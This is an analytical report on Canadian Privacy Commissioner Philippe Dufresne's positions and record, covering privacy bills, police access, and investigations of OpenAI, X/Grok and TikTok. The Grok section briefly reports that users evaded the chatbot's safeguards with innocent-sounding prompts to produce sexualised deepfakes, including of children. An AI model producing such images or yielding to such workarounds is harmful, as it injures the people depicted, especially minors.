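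The link between trust and participation is the weakest part of the argument. People already use many services they neither trust nor understand. Cheryl Gallant, a Conservative MP, pointed out that Tim Hortons customers could not redeem their points without the app. More trust might make people share more data or try optional services, but at the hearings Dufresne gave no evidence of how large this effect would be.

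Dufresne said that trusted rules would give Canadian companies more credibility in Europe and other markets. Therrien had argued similarly in his farewell speech, saying that Germany and South Korea were ahead of Canada in innovation despite stricter privacy laws. This is decent evidence that strict laws and innovation can coexist, but it does not show that the laws helped, since those countries differ from Canada in many other ways.

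### Compliance costs and innovation

Several legislators worried about the effect on business. Ryan Williams, a Conservative MP, said the biggest criticism of C-11 had been that it could stifle innovation. Senator Colin Deacon asked how Dufresne would manage the burden of complying with a new law. Senator Amina Gerba asked how he would protect people without holding back firms like Shopify, which began as a small snowboard retailer and became a global company that depends on personal data.

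Dufresne replied that privacy doesn't stifle innovation any more than human rights do. He accepted that compliance takes work, and listed the rules on health and safety, pay equity, accessibility and financial disclosure that he had to apply at the House. He thought regulators should make compliance easier, for instance by giving small companies templates and guidance. He also favoured rules that matched those of the provinces and other countries, and raised the possibility of an advisory council that would include industry.

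These measures could lower the cost for a small company but would not remove it, and he did not estimate how much would remain. In November he went further, saying that privacy costs become investments when organisations consider privacy from the start. He cited a survey by the technology company Cisco in which 81% of respondents reported returns on their privacy spending. This is weak support, because the organisations were judging money they had already spent.

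### The cases legislators put to him

Senator Donald Plett said he routinely clicked "I agree" on apps without understanding the terms, and asked whether such consent meant anything. Dufresne admitted that he often did not understand them either. He said that if a lawyer could not follow the terms, it was unrealistic to expect other people to. He wanted clearer terms, but also legal limits that would apply regardless of what people clicked.

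Plett then asked whether travellers should be able to fill in a paper form instead of using ArriveCAN, the app that the government required for entering Canada. Dufresne had not considered the issue. He said that people have different expectations of privacy at a border, and that the government should use privacy by design, which means building in privacy protection from the start. This did not answer Plett's question. Dufresne's own test of necessity would seem to favour Plett, at least if a paper form could serve the same purpose with less data.

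Senator Percy Downe asked about yearly polygraph tests for border officers. Dufresne would not comment on a hypothetical case, but said the more intrusive a measure is, the stronger the need for it must be. He was more direct about a bill to let border officers search phones on the basis of a "reasonable general concern". When Senator David Wells pressed him for his own view, he said the established standard of "reasonable grounds to suspect" was objective and more likely to survive in court, unless the government could justify its new one.

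The Liberal MP Iqra Khalid asked whether the government should impose a moratorium on facial recognition. Dufresne said one might be appropriate in some situations, but he put more weight on having clear rules. He thought the guidelines that Canada's privacy commissioners had recently issued were a good starting point until Parliament passed a law. They allowed the technology in appropriate cases if its use was necessary, proportionate and minimally intrusive.

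Dufresne was firmest when Villemure asked whether large companies could regulate themselves. He said self-regulation would not give people the confidence that a law would. At the Canadian Human Rights Commission, he had met leaders who wanted to do the right thing but had many legal obligations, and who naturally put those with deadlines and penalties ahead of voluntary ideals. When Villemure raised practices that are legal but unethical, Dufresne asked whether they should stay legal.

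Gallant asked whether telecoms and web giants should need permission from Dufresne's office before using or selling metadata from people's phones. Dufresne thought requiring permission in every case was unrealistic and suggested requiring it only for some of the more serious ones.

### Fines, orders and the proposed tribunal

Dufresne supported stronger powers for the office. Under PIPEDA, the office could make recommendations but had to go to court to make them binding, which took time. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that he hoped not to need fines often, but that their existence would make companies take the office's views more seriously.

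Dufresne was more guarded about who should impose the fines. Therrien had asked for the power to impose them directly, subject to court review, as some provinces allowed or proposed. When Williams asked Dufresne for a yes or no on whether his office should enforce penalties, he replied, "That's up to Parliament, but I will act accordingly."

C-11 would have created a tribunal to review the commissioner's decisions on penalties. Dufresne shared Therrien's concern that this would add delay and leave the federal commissioner with less authority than provincial ones. Unlike Therrien, he was open to other arrangements, including a direct appeal to the Federal Court of Appeal or a specialised tribunal.

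He also wanted rules that would let people understand how an algorithm reached a decision about them and, ideally, challenge it. His human rights background was relevant because he worried that such systems could profile people. He pointed to C-11 and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as possible models but did not propose specific wording.

Although he deferred to Parliament, Dufresne told MPs that as commissioner he would say what legislation should contain, which he had not usually done as law clerk. Senator Diane Bellemare asked whether he would publicly criticise a bill without being invited to. He said he would decide case by case, but his first impression was that an officer of Parliament had a duty to speak.

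Like its predecessor, C-11, Bill C-27 proposed a tribunal to hear the commissioner's requests for heavy fines. In September 2022, Dufresne would not give his position on the bill until Parliament debated it, according to IT World Canada. By November he was calling it an improvement on both C-11 and PIPEDA, and was waiting to advise Parliament on how to improve it further.

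## Strategic priorities for the privacy office and their results so far

Dufresne launched a strategic plan for the office on 22 January 2024, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner kicks off Data Privacy Week with launch of strategic plan* (2024). The plan runs to 2027 and turns the three-part vision he presented in 2022 into three priorities. Bill C-27 was still before Parliament at the time of the launch, so the office had to prepare for a new law that might never pass.

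### The plan for 2024 to 2027

The first priority is to protect privacy with "maximum impact", which mostly means choosing work carefully, since the office is small. In its *Strategic Plan 2024-2027* (2024), the office promised to use data to spot trends, write guidance where organisations most needed it, work more closely with other regulators and set up a task force to prepare for a new privacy law.

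The second priority is addressing technological change, especially generative AI. The office promised to train its staff, build ties with technology companies and universities, and publish practical standards such as model contract clauses.

The third priority is children's privacy. The office said it would consult young people directly, study how they use online services, and prioritize investigations and data breaches that involve them.

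The plan has no numerical targets and leaves the measures to annual business plans. Some of its expected outcomes are too vague to test, such as law reforms "positively influenced by our interventions". Better tests are whether organisations changed their practices after an investigation and whether Parliament adopted the office's recommendations.

Dufresne acknowledged in the plan that the office did not have enough money to review data breach reports thoroughly and on time. He also acknowledged that the office would have to rely more on its partners and existing laws if law reform failed.

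Breach reports also show how hard it is to measure the office's impact. In *Making an impact* (2024), a speech given three days after the launch, Dufresne told federal privacy staff that institutions had reported about 300 breaches in 2022–23, more than a third fewer than the year before. He did not believe there had been fewer breaches, because many institutions that hold sensitive information had never reported one. His office built an app to help institutions judge whether a breach was serious enough to report, which should increase the number of reported breaches if it works.

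The priorities were still in place two years later. Dufresne named children's privacy as one in his October 2025 *Appearance before the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs*, and technological change as another in a February 2026 *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee*.

### What the Commissioner can compel

Under PIPEDA, the Commissioner can investigate complaints, start his own investigations and audit companies. He can make a company produce records, and he can enter its premises to examine them and talk to people there, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), an analysis of how a proposed replacement for PIPEDA would affect constitutional rights.

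Dufresne can compel companies to give him evidence, but he cannot fine them or order them to change their practices. He can recommend changes, publish his findings and go to court if a company refuses. He also relies on federal institutions agreeing to carry out his recommendations. Quebec's privacy regulator, by contrast, can issue orders.

### Bill C-27 and the proposed digital regulator

Dufresne's first attempt to change the law failed. In May 2023 he wrote to MPs that Bill C-27 was "a step in the right direction" but should recognise privacy as a fundamental right, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed overhaul of Canada's private sector privacy law* (2023). C-27 died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*.

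Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The law firm Fasken, in *Bill C-36* (2026), counts it as the third attempt in six years to reform private-sector privacy law. In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Dufresne welcomed the bill's recognition of privacy as a fundamental right and of the best interests of children, its stronger enforcement powers, and the duty it would place on companies to assess privacy risks.

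But the bill would give those powers to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would take over the private sector. Dufresne's office would keep only its oversight of federal institutions under the Privacy Act. The new regulator could issue binding orders and impose fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to CFJC Today.

One member of the new body would serve as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, investigating complaints and issuing notices that propose orders or penalties. The wider Commission would review those notices, and companies could appeal some decisions to the Federal Court. In 2022 Dufresne worried that the tribunal in C-11 would slow enforcement. The review stage in C-36 could do the same, although it would take place inside the regulator.

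Most of the criticism is about independence. The Privacy Commissioner reports to Parliament, but cabinet would appoint the new Commission, which would report to Solomon, according to *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign page by the digital rights group OpenMedia. OpenMedia objects that Solomon is also responsible for attracting AI investment. The Government of Canada (2026) describes the new law as a key part of its national AI strategy. A privacy lawyer's blog post, *PIPEDA Replacement Tabled in House of Commons* (2026), says the bill "completely sidelines" the Commissioner. In July, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia discussed the change in *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada's Privacy Commissioner*, a Law Bytes podcast episode whose full title calls the move "unnecessarily risky".

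Some experts have praised the idea of a single digital regulator, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. The Commission would also enforce Bill C-34, which covers social media and chatbots. Many of the hardest cases involve both privacy and safety, which is a reason for the two regulators to work together, but it doesn't explain why the combined regulator should answer to a minister.

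In June, Dufresne noted the transfer without taking a side and said he would give Parliament his recommendations later. Law professor Michael Geist estimates that the law would not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Dufresne's term ends in June 2029, so if Geist is right, Dufresne will spend all of it enforcing PIPEDA, and the preparations he planned for a new private-sector law will mostly benefit another body.

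### Police access to subscriber information

The government's "lawful access" bill, C-22, would make it easier for police and intelligence agencies to get personal data from companies. It replaced provisions in an earlier bill, C-2, on which Dufresne had made written recommendations in November 2025. Some of the changes in C-22 matched his recommendations, according to his office. These changes are some of the best evidence of his influence on legislation, although others had also criticised C-2.

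C-22 would create a new production order, a court order that makes a service provider hand over information about a subscriber. Police would have to show a judge that they have reasonable grounds to suspect a crime and that the information would help their investigation. The government says the information is not very sensitive because it identifies clients and services but does not include the contents of messages.

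Dufresne answered this on 2 November 2026, after the bill had passed the House of Commons and reached the Senate. He told senators that the order could apply to healthcare providers, lawyers and dating apps, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner calls for new curbs on government's 'lawful access' bill* (2026). This is a good reply to the government because simply being a client of a clinic or a dating app can be sensitive information, even if nobody reads the person's messages.

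He recommended limiting the order to a fixed list of identifiers and to telecommunications companies. If the government refused, he wanted it at least to exclude medical and legally privileged information. In 2022 he had defended "reasonable grounds to suspect" as an objective standard for searching phones at the border. He objected that C-22 would give access to too much information on this fairly low threshold.

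He also wanted a general rule that every obligation under the bill be necessary and proportionate, and for companies to be able to get an independent assessment of how an order would affect their operations (Cole, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Bill C-22 must change to protect Canadians*). Other critics went further. The messaging service Signal said it would stop operating in Canada if the bill became law, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the bill would create a surveillance state in practice. Dufresne asked for amendments and acknowledged that the bill had improved.

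### The ChatGPT investigation

Much of the office's work on AI began before the plan. In December 2023, the office and its provincial and territorial counterparts published principles for generative AI. Dufresne has argued throughout that Canada's existing privacy laws already apply to AI, even though they need modernising.

The main test of this was an investigation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It began on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association, and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it. They published their findings on 6 May 2026.

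The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information to train its early models. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible web pages, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The pages included social media and discussion forums, where people had written about their health or politics, and some of the information was about children.

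OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected this because much of the information was sensitive and people who posted it could not have expected a company to train an AI model on it. They also found that OpenAI had not tested how accurately ChatGPT described individuals.

Deletion was a harder problem because OpenAI said it could not remove a person's information from a trained model. Instead, it blocks the person's details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training, but only if it can verify that the details belong to that person. This may be impossible for someone with a common name.

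OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, but during the investigation it retired the two models in question and built a tool to mask names, phone numbers and other details in its training data. It also promised clearer notices within three months, more readable copies of users' data within six, and quarterly reports to the regulators until it had met all its commitments.

The regulators disagreed about whether OpenAI's changes and promises were enough. Dufresne found the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but that these measures would fix the problem. British Columbia and Alberta considered the complaint unresolved because their laws require consent that OpenAI cannot obtain for data it collected from the web. Quebec considered the consent and retention issues unresolved, according to the overview.

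Dufresne's office explained that PIPEDA gave it more room for a "pragmatic and flexible" interpretation. One of its reasons was that the public now knows more about AI, so people's reasonable expectations have changed. This argument is awkward because a company could make a practice easier to justify by continuing it until people get used to it. Calling privacy a fundamental right also seems to have had a limited effect so far, since the office still balanced privacy against business needs, as PIPEDA requires.

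The investigation took just over three years, and OpenAI had retired both models by the time it ended. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026), Dufresne said his office had identified the issues early and that its recommendations had led to better protection. This partly answers concerns about speed, because OpenAI made many of its changes before the report came out. But people whose information had gone into the early models waited three years to learn that OpenAI had broken the law.

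### X and Grok

The office moved much faster on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. The office had been investigating X since February 2025, after a complaint about the use of personal information to train AI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). On 15 January 2026, Dufresne opened a case about sexualised deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. The findings came out on 11 June and covered only the deepfakes.

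In late December 2025, xAI had added a button that let people edit images on X, including other users' photos. Some users got around Grok's safeguards with innocent-sounding words. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised deepfakes in 11 days, including more than 23,000 images of children. Dufresne's office did not endorse a particular figure, but X and xAI did not deny that such images existed.

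The companies argued that users were responsible for what they created, and that PIPEDA did not require consent because users made the images for personal or artistic purposes. The office disagreed in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), finding that X and xAI had collected the photos and run the tool as a business, so they needed valid consent from the people shown. It also found that PIPEDA applied to the companies, although they were American, because they had a real and substantial connection to Canada, where X had about 8.8 million daily users.

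The office also found that the companies could have prevented much of the harm by building stronger safeguards before launch, at a comparable cost. xAI had rated the occasional production of such images as a "low" risk in its own risk assessment. The finding reflects Dufresne's argument for privacy by design. "These measures should've been put in place at the outset", he said, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

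X said its later measures had cut violations by about half. The office replied that X had not given the original number and that people could still make and share the images. It recommended suspending Grok's image generator until the companies could show that their safeguards worked.

The companies disputed the findings and refused to suspend the tool, but agreed to independent audits, regular monitoring and a formal process for assessing new products. Dufresne declared the complaint well-founded but not resolved.

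Dufresne could not impose the suspension himself. OpenMedia complains that companies which violate privacy rights "routinely face no meaningful financial consequences" in Canada, and Dufresne agrees that the law is too weak. When he released the findings, he again asked for the power to issue orders and fines (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). He also wanted a legal duty to assess high-risk activities in advance, since an order or a fine would usually come after the harm.

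### Personalised pricing

On 23 November 2026, Dufresne told the Commons ethics committee that his office would consult on personalised pricing, in which a company uses personal information to decide which price or offer to show someone. The office plans to publish guidance in 2027, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026).

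PIPEDA already requires companies to have an appropriate purpose for using personal information, get meaningful consent and be open about how they use it. The guidance could explain how these rules apply to pricing before a major investigation, which is the sort of early work the plan called for. But it would not give Dufresne any new way to enforce the rules.

### TikTok and age checks

The office's most prominent case on children's privacy was an investigation of TikTok, which it began in 2023 with the same three provincial regulators. In September 2025, the four regulators reported that TikTok had not done enough to keep out children under 13 and had collected sensitive information from many of them. TikTok agreed to strengthen its age checks.

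In October 2025, Dufresne supported Bill S-209, a Senate bill to keep young people off pornography sites. Age checks create a privacy problem because adults may have to prove their age too, and a record of who visits such sites is very sensitive. But Dufresne told senators that companies could check ages while protecting privacy, according to the Senate of Canada. In February 2026, he said that age checks should be transparent and secure, collect as little data as possible, and not use the data for other purposes, according to openparliament.ca.

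His office has since published guidance for websites and for developers of age-checking systems, and is preparing a children's privacy code, according to Lexpert's *Federal privacy commissioner's new age assurance guidance aims for safer online experience*. In July 2026, it also released a statement by the G7 privacy regulators on age assurance, according to Jerome (2026), *Privacy commissioner, G7 counterparts release statement on privacy-preserving age assurance*.

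Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would go further. It would set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on designated social media services and require age checks there and on pornography sites, according to the technology law clinic CIPPIC (2026). It would also regulate AI chatbots.

Dufresne welcomed the government's efforts to make the internet safer for children. But a joint statement he signed in September 2024 described age checks as a way to protect children online, "not to block their access to the digital world". C-34's minimum age of 16 is in some tension with that statement, because it would block younger teenagers from having accounts on some services. On 1 December 2026, he told MPs that C-34 and the Senate's pornography bill could coexist (Collins, 2026, *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*).
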